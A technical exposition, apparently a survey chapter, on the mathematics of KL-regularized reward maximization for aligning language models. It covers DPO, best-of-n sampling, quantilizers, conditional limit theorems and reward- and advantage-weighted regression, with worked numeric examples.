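At β = 1, the logarithms of the probability ratios for A, B and C are −0.77, 0.23 and 1.23. Adding log Z (0.77) to each gives the original rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Without log Z, we still know that C's reward is 2 higher than A's.

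Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, built a training method on this inversion. The usual procedure collects human comparisons between pairs of replies, trains a reward model to predict them, and then uses reinforcement learning to maximize the predicted reward with a KL penalty. The reward model commonly relies on the Bradley–Terry model of preferences, in which

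p(people prefer y1 to y2) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(r(y2) − r(y1)))

Under this model, people would prefer C to A about 88% of the time and B to A about 73% of the time. Only the difference in reward matters, and both replies answer the same prompt, so β log Z cancels. One can therefore write the probability of each preference in terms of the policy and the reference model alone:

p(people prefer y1 to y2) = 1 ÷ (1 + exp(β log(π(y2)/π0(y2)) − β log(π(y1)/π0(y1))))

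Direct Preference Optimization (DPO) adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the probability of the recorded preferences. This is an ordinary classification problem that requires no separate reward model and no sampling from the policy during training. Each update raises the probability of the preferred reply relative to the rejected one, with more weight on pairs that the policy's implied reward ranks wrongly. When Rafailov and colleagues removed this weighting, they found that the model could degenerate.

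The method can't recover the absolute level of the reward, because rewards of 5, 6 and 7 would produce the same preferences and the same best policy as 0, 1 and 2. Rafailov and colleagues prove that this doesn't matter for their purpose, because under mild assumptions every set of rewards consistent with the preference model has an equivalent version that a policy can represent.

In experiments on models with up to six billion parameters, DPO controlled the sentiment of generated text better than proximal policy optimization (PPO), a widely used reinforcement-learning algorithm. It also matched or exceeded the quality of existing methods in summarization and single-turn dialogue. So the inversion is useful in practice, but the two procedures have the same optimum in theory only if they arrive at the same reward. When one does better, they have either fit different rewards to the data or approximated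 the optimum differently.

### Premises and interpretations

The equation J(π) = β log Z − β KL(π, π*) is a mathematical identity, so it holds whatever r measures, and we can use it without assuming that an optimality variable exists.

Training should end at π* only if two further conditions hold. First, the network must be able to represent π*, which isn't guaranteed because π* is the optimum over all distributions and a network can represent only some of them. Dymetman shows that maximizing J within any restricted set still minimizes the reverse KL divergence from π*, but the closest available policy may be far away. Second, the policy must control everything that the reward depends on. A model that writes a single reply does, but an agent that searches the web doesn't choose what the websites return. Hwang and colleagues keep the simple formula by treating the environment's responses as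 part of the policy. This notation is convenient, but training doesn't give the agent control over those responses.

Even when both conditions hold, an algorithm may not find the optimum. Fan notes that PPO and similar methods optimize substitutes for J, and claims only that the targets are equivalent. Korbak (2024), in *Aligning language models with human preferences*, writes that training on human feedback implements conditioning "in the limit", and distinguishes this from the stronger hypothesis that the policies developers obtain in practice are best seen as conditional models. The proof supports the claim about the limit, but confirming the stronger hypothesis would require evidence from trained networks.

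Calling the target a posterior means interpreting π0 as a prior and exp(r/β) as a likelihood. The designer chooses this likelihood. Fan calls it a "pseudo-likelihood", and the result a generalized Bayesian update. Different choices of likelihood give different posteriors from the same preferences. For example, *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) conditions on a reply being "good", meaning that its reward exceeds a reference value for the prompt.

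If the reference value in the example is 1, the reward of B, and the likelihood is the Bradley–Terry probability of beating it, then the likelihoods are 0.27 for A, 0.5 for B and 0.73 for C. The posterior is then about 0.42, 0.39 and 0.19, so A remains the most likely answer, whereas exp(r) makes it the least likely. The Bradley–Terry probability can't exceed one, so a very high reward adds little beyond a fairly high one. When a developer combines several goals, such as being helpful and harmless, a reply therefore needs to do reasonably well on each, whereas with exp(r) it can make up for being harmful by being extremely helpful.

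KL-regularized maximization also yields this alternative posterior when β = 1 and the reward is the logarithm of the chosen likelihood. Any Bayesian update with a positive likelihood therefore has a matching KL-regularized objective. The equivalence doesn't determine which likelihood a designer should choose.

The meaning of the imagined evidence is also unclear. Korbak and colleagues define the optimality variable as the event that a language model is optimal, but their formula gives the probability of optimality for each text, so the posterior is a distribution over texts, not a belief about which model is best. In his later thesis, Korbak keeps the formula but describes the evidence as the assumption that the policy is optimal at trading off reward against fit to the prior. This description matches the training objective better, but it puts the prior in the evidence as well as in its usual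 place.

The KL penalty also has a justification that doesn't involve Bayes' rule. Rafailov and colleagues say that it preserves variety and keeps the policy near the texts on which the reward model is accurate. A developer can use the same objective for these reasons and regard the posterior as a mathematical by-product.

### β as an amount of evidence

In ordinary Bayesian updating, the likelihood fixes how strongly to update. KL-regularized maximization reproduces an ordinary update when the reward is the logarithm of a real likelihood and β = 1. Korbak and colleagues give the example of a reward equal to the log-probability that a text is inoffensive. Tilting by this reward conditions the model on producing inoffensive text, according to whatever supplies the probability.

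The update counts the evidence 1/β times, which is exactly once only when β = 1. In the earlier example of a program that passes a test, ordinary updating gave a probability of 0.43 that the program was correct. Setting β = 0.5 squares each likelihood, which raises the probability to 0.69. This would be correct if the program had passed two independent tests, but it passed only one. Applying the β = 1 update twice to the three answers likewise gives the β = 0.5 row of the table.

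Rewards learned from comparisons have a natural unit because the Bradley–Terry model converts differences in reward into odds. People prefer C to A at odds of about 7.4 to 1. At β = 1, the tilt multiplies the reference model's odds of C against A, which are 1 to 6, by 7.4, giving about 1.2 to 1. At β = 0.1, it multiplies them by 7.4 to the tenth power, or about 485 million, which is equivalent to combining ten independent pieces of evidence of that strength. Even at β = 1, we must also stipulate that a preference is evidence of optimality.

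Dymetman argues that β has no transparent meaning, and proposes choosing the desired result and working out β from it. For example, if the reward is 1 for valid outputs and 0 for invalid ones, a developer could ask for 90% valid outputs. If the reference model produces valid outputs 10% of the time, β must be about 0.228. If it does so half the time, β must be about 0.455, and if it already reaches 90%, no tilting is needed. The same β therefore gives different rates of valid outputs for different reference models.

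Dymetman's proposal is more practical than guessing at β, but it departs further from learning from evidence, because the designer picks the conclusion and sets the strength of the evidence to match. Raising the share of valid outputs from 10% to 90% requires evidence that favours valid outputs by 81 to 1, while raising it from 50% requires only 9 to 1. In Bayesian updating, the strength of the evidence doesn't depend on how far the probability has to move.

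### Limitations the authors acknowledge

Korbak and colleagues call their proposal preliminary and say it offers little guidance on practical choices such as hyperparameters, including β. They also take the reward model as given, although it is only a proxy for what people want, and a language model trained against it can exploit its mistakes. The people who supply the comparisons also disagree with one another. In two studies that Korbak and colleagues cite, annotators agreed 68% and 72% of the time. Even a perfect approximation of the posterior would reproduce any errors in the reward that defines it.

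They also mention an empirical pattern that their account doesn't explain. Bai and colleagues found in 2022 that expected reward rises during training roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL divergence from the reference model. The tilted distributions have this property in one simple case. If rewards under the reference model are normally distributed with standard deviation s, the optimal policy at each β gains s × √(2 × KL) in expected reward. But this formula applies to the optimal policies for different values of β, while Bai and colleagues measured policies partway through training, before they had reached any optimum. The equivalence concerns only the endpoint of training, so an explanation would have to show why policies stay close to that optimal family along the way.

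## Conditioning on success, reweighting by reward and picking the best

Conditioning on success gives the tilted distribution when the probability of success is taken to grow exponentially with reward. A designer might use a simpler method, such as discarding every answer below a pass mark, or drawing several answers and keeping the best. These methods usually give different distributions, but they coincide in some important cases.

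### The three answers under each method

In the running example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Threshold conditioning removes every answer with a reward below a chosen level and rescales the remaining probabilities to sum to 1. A threshold of 1 removes A, and dividing the other two probabilities by their sum, 0.4, gives 0.75 for B and 0.25 for C. A threshold of 2 leaves only C. The surviving answers keep their relative odds, so both results are filtered distributions.

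Best-of-n sampling draws n answers from the reference model and returns the one with the highest reward. With two draws, it returns A only if both draws are A, which has probability 0.6² = 0.36. It returns C if at least one draw is C, which has probability 1 − 0.9² = 0.19. It returns B with the remaining probability, 0.45.

A quantilizer ranks the reference model's answers by reward and samples from a top fraction of their total probability. If that fraction is a fifth, it includes all of C's 0.1 and 0.1 of B's 0.3, so the quantilizer chooses each with probability 0.5.

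| Method | A | B | C | Expected reward | KL from π0 | Highest possible reward at that KL |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference model | 0.60 | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0 | 0.50 |
| Condition on r ≥ 1 | 0 | 0.75 | 0.25 | 1.25 | 0.92 | 1.51 |
| Condition on r = 2 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |
| Tilted distribution, β = 1 | 0.28 | 0.38 | 0.34 | 1.06 | 0.30 | 1.06 |
| Best of two | 0.36 | 0.45 | 0.19 | 0.83 | 0.12 | 0.85 |
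| Quantilizer, top fifth | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 | 1.50 | 1.06 | 1.59 |
| Maximizer | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2.00 | 2.30 | 2.00 |

The last column gives the expected reward of the tilted distribution that has the same KL divergence from the reference model. Best of two comes close to this limit. Conditioning on a reward of at least 1 falls well short, because it removes A but leaves B three times as likely as C.

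Threshold conditioning is nevertheless the best method for a stricter requirement. Suppose every answer must succeed, and let p0 be the reference model's success rate. For any policy q that never fails,

KL(q, π0) = KL(q, filtered distribution) + log(1/p0)

The second term is the same for all such policies, so the filtered distribution is the closest of them to the reference model. For this reason, *Whatever Remains Must Be True* (Kruszewski, Erbacher and colleagues, 2025) uses it as an explicit training target. The paper studies theorem proving, where correct proofs of a hard theorem may be rare, and the filtered distribution keeps every correct proof the reference model could have produced.

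In the example, requiring a reward of at least 1 from every answer gives a KL divergence from the original policy of log(1/0.4), or 0.92. If only the average reward has to reach 1.25, the closest policy is the tilted distribution with β of about 0.76, which has a KL divergence of 0.51. It still gives answer A 19% of the time but makes up for this by giving C more often.

The quantilizer limits how much more likely any single answer can become. Sampling from the top fifth makes an answer at most five times as likely as it was under the reference model, and no other policy within that limit has a higher expected reward. If some answers do harm that the reward doesn't measure, the expected harm also grows at most fivefold. Best-of-n has a similar limit of n, since it can return an answer only if at least one of the n draws produces it. The KL penalty instead limits the average log-ratio, so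 at a small β the tilted distribution can make a one-in-a-million answer almost certain if its reward is high enough.

The methods also differ in how much the size of a reward matters. If C's reward rises from 2 to 20, threshold conditioning, best-of-n and the quantilizer give the same probabilities, because the answers keep their ranking and stay on the same side of the threshold. The tilted distribution at β = 1, however, now gives C almost every time. A designer who trusts a reward model to rank replies but not to measure how much better one is than another therefore has a reason to prefer the methods based on ranks.

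### Pass-or-fail rewards

Most of these differences disappear when the reward is 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The methods then change only the total probability of passing and keep the reference model's relative odds among passes and among fails, provided that best-of-n and the quantilizer break ties at random.

In the earlier example, the model has five outputs, three of them valid, and produces a valid one half the time. Best of two raises this to 75%, with probabilities of 0.15, 0.33 and 0.27 for the valid outputs and 0.125 for each invalid one. The tilted distribution at β = 0.91 is the same, and so is the distribution of a quantilizer that samples from the top two-thirds. A quantilizer that samples from the top half or less gives the filtered distribution.

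Dymetman derives formulas that connect the penalty strength, the success rate and the KL cost. If p0 is the reference model's success rate and μ is the tilted distribution's, then

μ = p0 × exp(1/β) ÷ (1 − p0 + p0 × exp(1/β))

1/β = log(μ/(1 − μ)) + log((1 − p0)/p0)

KL(tilted distribution, π0) = μ log(μ/p0) + (1 − μ) log((1 − μ)/(1 − p0))

Any one of β, μ and the KL divergence therefore determines the other two. The formulas also give the KL divergences for the 90% target discussed earlier. The last two columns show the KL divergence from removing all failures and the number of draws best-of-n needs to reach at least 90%.

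| Reference success rate | 1/β | β | KL cost of 90% success | KL cost of 100% success | Draws for best-of-n |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.39 | 0.228 | 1.76 | 2.30 | 22 |
| 50% | 2.20 | 0.455 | 0.37 | 0.69 | 4 |
| 90% | 0 | no tilt needed | 0 | 0.11 | 1 |

No positive β achieves 100% success, but the KL divergence needed to reach 100% is finite. For the weakest model, the divergence rises from 1.76 at 90% success to 2.22 at 99%, and it never exceeds log(1/p0) = 2.30. Raising success from 90% to 99% requires lowering β from 0.228 to 0.147, and β must keep falling as the target approaches 100%.

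### What happens as β approaches zero

As β falls, the tilted distribution produces fewer failures and approaches the filtered distribution. Kruszewski and colleagues prove that each output's probability converges to its probability under the filtered distribution. Dymetman adds that the forward KL divergence, KL(filtered, tilted), goes to zero. In the formulas above, this divergence equals log(1/μ), which is 0.105 at 90% success and 0.010 at 99%.

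The reverse KL divergence, KL(tilted, filtered), is infinite at every positive β, because the tilted distribution gives some probability to failed replies, which the filtered distribution excludes. If the reference model succeeds half the time and β is 0.05, about one in 485 million replies from the tilted distribution fails, so the two distributions are very hard to tell apart by their outputs even though the divergence is infinite.

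The infinite value does matter for training, because a measure that is infinite for every ordinary language model can't distinguish a good model from a bad one. The forward KL divergence is finite for these models, so a developer who wants to target the filtered distribution directly can use that instead.

Letting β approach zero also differs from setting it to zero. With no penalty, every policy that always passes gets the same score, 1. In the five-output example, the filtered distribution scores 1 − 0.69β, while a policy that always gives the first valid output scores 1 − 2.30β. The gap shrinks as β falls, but the filtered distribution scores higher for any positive β. Dymetman concludes that even a tiny penalty selects one policy from the infinitely many that always pass.

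This preference applies only when the filtered distribution is compared with other policies that pass equally often. Dymetman compares two more candidates for the five-output model. The first passes 93% of the time and keeps the reference odds among valid outputs. The second passes 98% of the time but puts 88% of its probability on one output. The first is much closer to the filtered distribution, but the second scores higher when β is below about 0.064, because its five extra percentage points of success outweigh its larger KL penalty. Neither scores higher than the filtered distribution at such a small β, so the comparison matters mainly when a model can't represent that distribution. A later section describes Dymetman's test of such a case with a very small language model.

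With graded rewards, the distribution approaches the reference model conditioned on the outputs with the highest reward as β goes to zero. Dividing every weight by exp(highest reward/β) leaves the best outputs with weight π0(x) and each other output with weight π0(x) × exp(−shortfall/β), where the shortfall is the highest reward minus that output's reward. The weights of these other outputs go to zero with β.

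In the running example, the best set contains only C, so the limit is the maximizer. Suppose instead that C has two wordings with equal rewards and reference probabilities of 0.07 and 0.03. The limit gives them probabilities of 0.7 and 0.3. A policy that uses each wording half the time also maximizes expected reward, but it isn't the reference model conditioned on any set of outputs.

So conditioning and maximizing can produce the same distribution. As the KL penalty shrinks to zero, the distribution that maximizes the penalized reward approaches the reference distribution conditioned on the output being one of the best. Conditioning on a lower standard gives the same result only if all outputs that meet the standard are equally good.

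The limit is very sensitive to small differences in reward. If the second wording has a reward of 2.01 instead of 2, its probability is about 32% at β = 0.1, more than 99.9% at β = 0.001, and 100% in the limit. A reward model that gives finely graded scores rarely produces exact ties, so its limit is usually a single reply to each prompt. A pass-or-fail checker produces many ties, so its limit can preserve a variety of correct replies.

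The limit also requires that some output has the highest reward. If a better output always exists, there is no set of best outputs to condition on.

### Conditioning a batch on its average

Threshold conditioning applies a standard to each answer separately. Suppose we instead draw a batch of answers from the reference model, keep the batch only if its average reward is at least 1, and look at the first answer in each surviving batch. We can calculate its probabilities exactly for small batches:

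| Batch size | A | B | C | Share of batches that survive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.750 | 0.250 | 40% |
| 2 | 0.214 | 0.429 | 0.357 | 28% |
| 10 | 0.277 | 0.397 | 0.326 | 2.3% |
| Limit for large batches | 0.310 | 0.380 | 0.310 | approaches 0 |

With a batch of one, this is ordinary threshold conditioning. As the batch grows, A becomes possible again, because better answers in the batch can offset its low reward. The limit is the tilted distribution whose expected reward is exactly 1, which has a β of about 1.12.

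This is an example of the conditional limit theorem. Van Campenhout and Cover proved it for conditions on an average in *Maximum Entropy and Conditional Probability* (1981), and Csiszár extended it to a much wider class of conditions in *Sanov property, generalized I-projection and a conditional limit theorem* (1984). Csiszár, Cover and Choi state the general result in *Conditional Limit Theorems under Markov Conditioning* (1987). Any fixed number of draws from a large surviving batch behave like independent draws from the distribution that is closest to the original, in KL divergence, among those that meet the condition.

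Van Campenhout and Cover's proof for averages has two steps. The first is to tilt the reference model by exp(r/β), which multiplies the probability of a batch by a factor that depends only on its size and total reward. Batches with the same size and total therefore keep their relative odds, so once we know the total, the probabilities of individual answers are the same under the reference model and every tilted version of it.

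Second, we choose β so that the tilted distribution has the required average. A large batch from this distribution almost always has an average close to the required one, so conditioning on that average barely changes the distribution of a single answer, which stays close to the tilted distribution. The same argument applies when we condition on an average of at least 1, because higher averages are so much rarer that nearly all large batches meeting the condition only just reach 1.

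If the threshold is below the reference model's average reward, conditioning on the batch average has no effect in the limit of large batches. The reference model's average reward is 0.5, so nearly all large batches average above 0.4, and requiring them to do so leaves the three probabilities unchanged. Requiring a single answer to have a reward above 0.4 would instead eliminate A.

The theorem justifies the exponential better than stipulating a probability of optimality does. Its condition is an event that someone could check and doesn't involve an exponential. The threshold also determines β. Requiring an average of 1.06 gives β = 1, and requiring 1.59 gives β = 0.5.

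The designer still has to choose the threshold and decide to judge batches by their average reward. Suppose we instead keep a batch only if at least half of its answers have a reward of 1 or more. The limiting probabilities are then 0.5 for A, 0.375 for B and 0.125 for C. This isn't the tilted distribution for the original rewards, because B remains three times as likely as C.

Discarding batches is also not a practical way to produce the tilted distribution. By Sanov's theorem, the probability of keeping a batch falls roughly as exp(−n × KL), where n is the batch size and KL is the divergence of the limiting distribution from the reference model. In this example KL is 0.236, so for large batches each extra answer reduces the chance of keeping the batch by about a fifth.

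Van Campenhout and Cover had a physical question in mind. If we know the average energy of many gas particles, the probability that any one of them has a given velocity is proportional to that velocity's original probability times exp(−energy/temperature), up to constants. Rewards correspond to negative energies and β to the temperature, which is why people call β a temperature.

The theorem does not extend to Cauchy-distributed values, which are so prone to extremes that they have no mean. Van Campenhout and Cover show that, for these values, conditioning on an average has a vanishing effect on a single draw as the batch grows. Bounded rewards avoid this problem. The theorem also describes only a small part of each batch, because the draws in a complete batch must meet the condition together. *Entropy Concentration and the Empirical Coding Game* (2008) gives an explicit bound on how fast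 that part can grow with the batch.

### When best-of-n matches the tilted distribution

Best-of-n needs only samples and their rewards, so developers can use it without training the model or knowing its probabilities. It can make any reply at most n times more likely than under the reference model, so its KL divergence from that model is at most log n. *Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment* (Yang, Salamatian and colleagues, 2024) takes this bound from *Theoretical guarantees on the best-of-n alignment policy* (2024).

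When no two outputs have the same reward and each is very unlikely, the divergence is close to log n − (n − 1)/n, which is 0.19 for two draws and 1.40 for ten. The formula isn't accurate for the three answers because there are too few of them. Their actual divergences are 0.12 and 1.24. Even with unlimited draws, their divergence can't exceed 2.30, its value when C is always chosen.

Yang and colleagues set out to explain why best-of-n often does as well as more complicated training methods in experiments. They first prove that if a policy has no more KL divergence from the reference model than the tilted distribution does, and its expected reward is lower by ε, then its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is at most ε/β. For example, best of two has the same KL divergence from the reference model as the tilted distribution at β = 1.53, and its expected reward is about 0.02 lower,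 so its KL divergence from the tilted distribution is only about 0.014.

For their main result, they assume that the model draws each of a text's m tokens independently and that the text's reward is the sum of its tokens' rewards. They compare best-of-n, drawing exp(mδ) texts, with the tilted distribution whose KL divergence from the model is δ per token. The KL divergence of best-of-n from this tilted distribution, divided by m, goes to zero as the texts get longer.

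The conditional limit theorem suggests why. By Sanov's theorem, the probability that a text of m tokens has token frequencies with a KL divergence of d from the reference model is roughly exp(−md). Among exp(mδ) texts, we can therefore expect to see frequencies with a divergence of up to about δ. Best-of-n picks the text with the highest reward, and the frequencies with the highest reward for a given KL divergence are those of the tilted distribution.

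The divergence per token vanishes, but the total over the whole text may not, so the two distributions need not become identical. Yang and colleagues give an example with two tokens and two draws in which best-of-n makes the tokens depend on each other, though they are independent under both the reference model and the tilted distribution. Under best-of-n, the most rewarding token appears in each position with probability 0.334. If the positions were independent, it would appear in both with probability 0.112, but the actual probability is 0.078.

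The theorem also calls for too many draws to explain by itself why a few often work well in practice. With δ = 0.1, it calls for about 22,000 draws for a text of 100 tokens and 485 million for one of 200. Yang and colleagues' numerical tests are more relevant. With more than 1,000 possible outputs and randomly chosen probabilities and rewards, the divergence between the two distributions never exceeded 0.01 for any number of draws up to 1,000. With fewer than ten outputs, it stayed below 0.5. However, random rewards may not resemble those of a trained reward model.

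*The Asymptotics of Language Model Alignment with Memory* (Balasundaram and Rameshwar, 2026) extends the result to models in which each token depends on a fixed number of earlier tokens, with rewards that add up over neighbouring stretches of text. This is more realistic, since tokens in real text depend on the ones before them. But many rewards, such as whether a proof is correct, don't split into local parts.

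They also work out when the match is exact for a single output. Let F(r) be the share of the reference model's outputs with a reward of at most r. If rewards are continuous, so ties don't occur, best-of-n multiplies an output's probability density by n × F(r)^(n − 1). The tilted distribution multiplies it by exp(r/β) ÷ Z. The two agree only if log F(r) rises linearly with r up to the highest reward, which means that outputs' shortfalls from the highest reward follow an exponential distribution. If the average shortfall is τ, best-of-n is the tilted distribution with β = τ/(n − 1).

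Balasundaram and Rameshwar conclude that an exact match requires continuous rewards, but this depends on their assumption that no two outputs have the same reward. With pass-or-fail rewards, where ties are allowed, the match is exact even for a few outputs. Without ties, a finite set of outputs can still give a very close match. They consider d equally likely outputs with rewards that would give an exact match in the continuous case, and find that the divergence shrinks in proportion to 1/d². With ten draws and 100 outputs, the divergence is about 0.000016.

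With continuous rewards, the formula for F implies that best-of-n always samples from a tilted distribution with β = 1/(n − 1), where the reward is the logarithm of an output's percentile rank. How much this differs from tilting by the original reward depends on how the rewards are distributed. If they are normally distributed under the reference model, best of ten raises the expected reward by 1.54 standard deviations. Tilting by the original reward raises it by 1.67 at the same KL divergence from the reference model, so best of ten achieves about 92% of the maximum gain at that divergence.

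## Reward-weighted and advantage-weighted regression

Best-of-n sampling draws n answers every time someone uses the model. A developer can avoid this by training the model to imitate the better answers. The developer samples from a policy, weights each sample more heavily the higher its reward, and fits a new policy to the weighted samples by maximum likelihood, as in supervised learning. One round approximates conditioning on success, and repeated rounds usually move the policy towards one that maximizes reward.

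### Expectation-maximization

In *Using Expectation-Maximization for Reinforcement Learning*, Dayan and Hinton (1997) studied a procedure Hinton had proposed in 1989. They showed that, under certain circumstances, it always raises the average reward, even when it changes the policy's parameters by a large amount in one step. Their proof maps the procedure onto expectation-maximization (EM), a general method for fitting statistical models with unobserved quantities.

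The mapping makes the probability of success proportional to reward. In the running example, answers A, B and C have reference probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 and rewards of 0, 1 and 2. Halving the rewards gives success probabilities of 0, 0.5 and 1. The reference model's chance of success is 0.3 × 0.5 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.25, which is half its expected reward. Every policy's chance of success is half its expected reward, so making success more likely is the same problem as raising the expected reward.

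EM works with a lower bound on the log-probability of success, which holds for any distribution q over answers:

log p(success) ≥ average under q of [log π(x) + log p(success | x) − log q(x)]

The expectation step holds the policy π fixed and sets q to the posterior over answers given success, which makes the bound exact. In this example, q is 0 for A, 0.6 for B and 0.4 for C. The maximization step holds q fixed and maximizes the average of log π(x) under q over policies, which means imitating answers drawn from q. If the policy can take any form, it becomes q, and its expected reward rises from 0.5 to 1.4.

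This has the same form as the evidence lower bound used to derive the tilted distribution. In that derivation, the reference model stayed fixed as the prior, and training fitted the policy to a single posterior. In EM, however, the policy is itself the prior, so each round replaces the prior with the last posterior.

Inferring a posterior is therefore a different task from maximizing a likelihood. A single expectation step gives the probability of each answer given that the reference model succeeded, which here is 0, 0.6 and 0.4. Finding the policy that makes success most probable requires repeating both the expectation and maximization steps, and in this example the policy approaches always answering C.

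### How rounds compound

If the fit is exact and the rewards are fixed, each round multiplies every answer's probability by its weight. After k rounds, the policy is proportional to π0 times the kth power of the weight.

| Rounds | A, B, C with r as the weight | A, B, C with exp(r) as the weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 | 0.60, 0.30, 0.10 |
| 1 | 0, 0.60, 0.40 | 0.28, 0.38, 0.34 |
| 2 | 0, 0.43, 0.57 | 0.07, 0.27, 0.66 |
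| 5 | 0, 0.09, 0.91 | below 0.001, 0.02, 0.98 |

With exponential weights exp(r/β), each round maximizes expected reward minus β times the KL divergence from the previous policy. The weights multiply across rounds, so k rounds at β have a combined weight of exp(kr/β), the same as one round at β/k. The resulting policy maximizes expected reward minus β/k times the KL divergence from π0. For example, 100 rounds at β = 1 are equivalent to one round at β = 0.01.

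Weighting by the reward itself for k rounds also gives a tilted distribution, with log r as the reward and β = 1/k. Unlike with exponential weighting, adding a constant to every reward changes the result. In the example, adding 1 lowers C's probability after five rounds from 91% to about 70%, and adding 10 lowers it to 19%.

To stop the compounding, a developer can penalize distance from the original model as well as from the previous policy. Let β be the weight on the KL penalty for distance from the original model, and γ the weight on the KL penalty for distance from the previous policy. The policy that no longer changes between rounds is π0 × exp(r/β), renormalized. It doesn't depend on γ, which affects only how fast the policy approaches it. With both weights at 1, the first three rounds give the tilted distributions for penalty strengths of 2, 1.33 and 1.14, and the strength approaches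 1 in later rounds.

Some recent methods for image generators use both kinds of anchor. *Distribution-Based Regularization for Reward Fine-Tuning Diffusion and Flow Models* (2026) derives a common form for six of these methods, with separate coefficients for the pretrained model and a lagged copy of the current one. All six reduce to reward-weighted regression on the model's own samples, although some reductions are exact only if the samples come from the current model.

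### Reward-weighted regression

Peters and Schaal (2007) developed the method for robot arms in *Reinforcement Learning by Reward-weighted Regression for Operational Space Control*. An engineer wants to specify how the hand should move, but the robot needs commands for its joints, and many commands produce the same hand movement. Standard controllers calculate the commands from a model of the arm's mechanics, and small errors in that model can make the system unstable. Peters and Schaal wanted to learn the commands without such a model.

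The training data came from random movements. Whatever acceleration the hand had shown was treated as the one requested, so every sample showed a command that achieved the requested acceleration. The weights favoured commands close to a resting behaviour. A command with cost c received a weight of τ × exp(−τc), where τ corresponds to 1/β.

The policy draws each command from a normal distribution whose mean is a linear function of features of the state. Fitting this policy by weighted maximum likelihood is weighted least squares, which has an exact solution. Suppose the robot tried commands of 1, 2 and 3 in one state, with costs of 2, 1 and 0. With τ = 1, the normalized weights are about 0.09, 0.24 and 0.67, and weighting moves the mean command from 2 to about 2.58.

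The algorithm also adjusts τ. Each update sets the temperature, 1/τ, to the weighted average cost of the samples, so it falls as the controller improves. In a one-dimensional test, this made learning about four times as fast and helped the algorithm avoid poor local solutions.

The average of two valid commands may not be valid, so Peters and Schaal divided the arm's possible positions and velocities into small regions, with a separate linear controller for each. Within a region the arm's mechanics are nearly linear, so if several commands produce the same acceleration, their average does too.

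A simulated arm with three joints learned to trace a figure eight in about two hours of real-time training, with commands almost identical to the calculated optimum. An arm with seven joints took about six hours and tracked the figure almost as well, but its commands were further from the optimum. These tests show that the method can work on smooth problems with an immediate reward. Other researchers later extended it to tasks where the reward depends on a whole sequence of actions.

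### Convergence to an optimal policy

An EM procedure can stall at a local maximum or a saddle point, so steady improvement doesn't guarantee that the policy becomes optimal. Štrupl, Faccio and colleagues (2021), in *Reward-Weighted Regression Converges to a Global Optimum*, proved that it does under certain conditions. Let Q(s, a) be the expected return from taking action a in state s and following the current policy afterwards, and let V(s) be the average of Q over the policy's actions. These are ordinary averages, not the soft values used earlier. The exact update is

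new π(a | s) = π(a | s) × Q(s, a) ÷ V(s)

This is Bayes' rule, with Q as the likelihood and V as the evidence. *On the Convergence of Success Conditioning for Policy Optimization* (2026) therefore treats reward-weighted regression and repeated conditioning on success as the same update. One update gives a posterior, and by the theorem, the sequence of posteriors converges to an optimal policy.

The theorem has several conditions:

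- Every reward is positive, and the designer uses the rewards themselves as weights, with no transformation except a linear one.
- States and actions come from closed and bounded sets, and both the rewards and the environment's transition probabilities vary continuously with them.
- Later rewards count for less than earlier ones.
- The initial policy gives every action a positive probability and varies continuously across actions.
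- Each update uses the true values of Q and V, and the policy can take any form.

The proof first shows that no update lowers the value of any state, and that an update raises a state's value whenever the available actions differ in Q. Since the rewards are bounded above, the values must converge. The ratio of two actions' probabilities is their initial ratio multiplied by the ratio of their Q values at each update. Once the values have nearly converged, each update therefore reduces a worse action's probability relative to a better one's by at least a constant factor. An action that starts with zero probability stays at zero, so the initial policy must give every action positive probability.

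Although every step is a Bayesian update, in the long run the policy behaves like a maximizer. With finitely many states and actions, the gap to the optimal value shrinks at least geometrically after enough rounds, but it can shrink more slowly with continuous actions. If several actions tie for best, the theorem guarantees only that their combined probability approaches one.

The restriction to linear transformations excludes exponential weights, because when rewards are random, exponentiating them can change which action looks best. Štrupl and colleagues also note that shifting rewards upward to make them positive can slow convergence, as in the example above.

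The last condition is the least realistic, since a neural network trained on samples doesn't compute exact updates. *Fine-Tuning on Self-Generated and Reward-Weighted Data* (2026) relaxes part of this condition by proving convergence when each round stops after a fixed number of fitting steps.

### Deriving advantage-weighted regression

Reward-weighted regression had performed poorly with neural networks. Peng, Kumar and colleagues (2019), in *Advantage-Weighted Regression*, modified it for them. They start from data that some sampling policy μ has collected, and define the advantage of an action as its return minus the value of the state:

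A(s, a) = return after taking a in s − V(s)

A positive advantage means that the action did better than μ usually does from that state. The aim is a new policy π whose expected return exceeds μ's by as much as possible. This improvement equals the average advantage of π's actions over the states that π visits. Nobody knows those states before trying π, so Peng and colleagues use the states that μ visited instead. The substitution is accurate only if the two policies are similar, so they add a constraint:

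maximize the average advantage under π, subject to average KL(π, μ) ≤ ε

The Lagrangian turns the constraint into a penalty with a multiplier β:

average advantage under π + β × [ε − average KL(π, μ)]

The term βε doesn't depend on the policy. What remains is KL-regularized reward maximization, with the advantage as the reward and μ as the reference model, so the best policy in each state is the tilted distribution:

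π*(a | s) = μ(a | s) × exp(A(s, a)/β) ÷ Z(s)

A network can't store a separate distribution for every state, so the last step fits the network to π* by minimizing the forward KL, KL(π*, π). Only one part of this divergence depends on the network, the average of log π(a | s) under π*. Since π* is a reweighted version of μ, the stored samples are enough to estimate it:

maximize the average over the data of exp(A(s, a)/β) × log π(a | s)

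This is weighted imitation learning. It requires neither samples from the new policy nor the probabilities that μ assigned to its actions. A policy-gradient method for the same penalized objective would instead minimize the reverse KL to π*.

### The baseline, the buffer and the clip

The advantage is the return minus a baseline, the value V(s). In principle the baseline does not change the target, because it is constant within each state and Z(s) cancels it.

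The baseline matters in practice because the final formula leaves out Z(s), so the weights also determine how much each state counts. Suppose two actions in an easy state have returns of 10 and 11, and two in a hard state have returns of 0 and 1. With β = 1 and no baseline, the easy state's samples have about 22,000 times the weight of the hard state's, and a network of limited size will learn almost nothing about the hard state. With baselines of 10.5 and 0.5, the weights in both states are 0.61 and 1.65.

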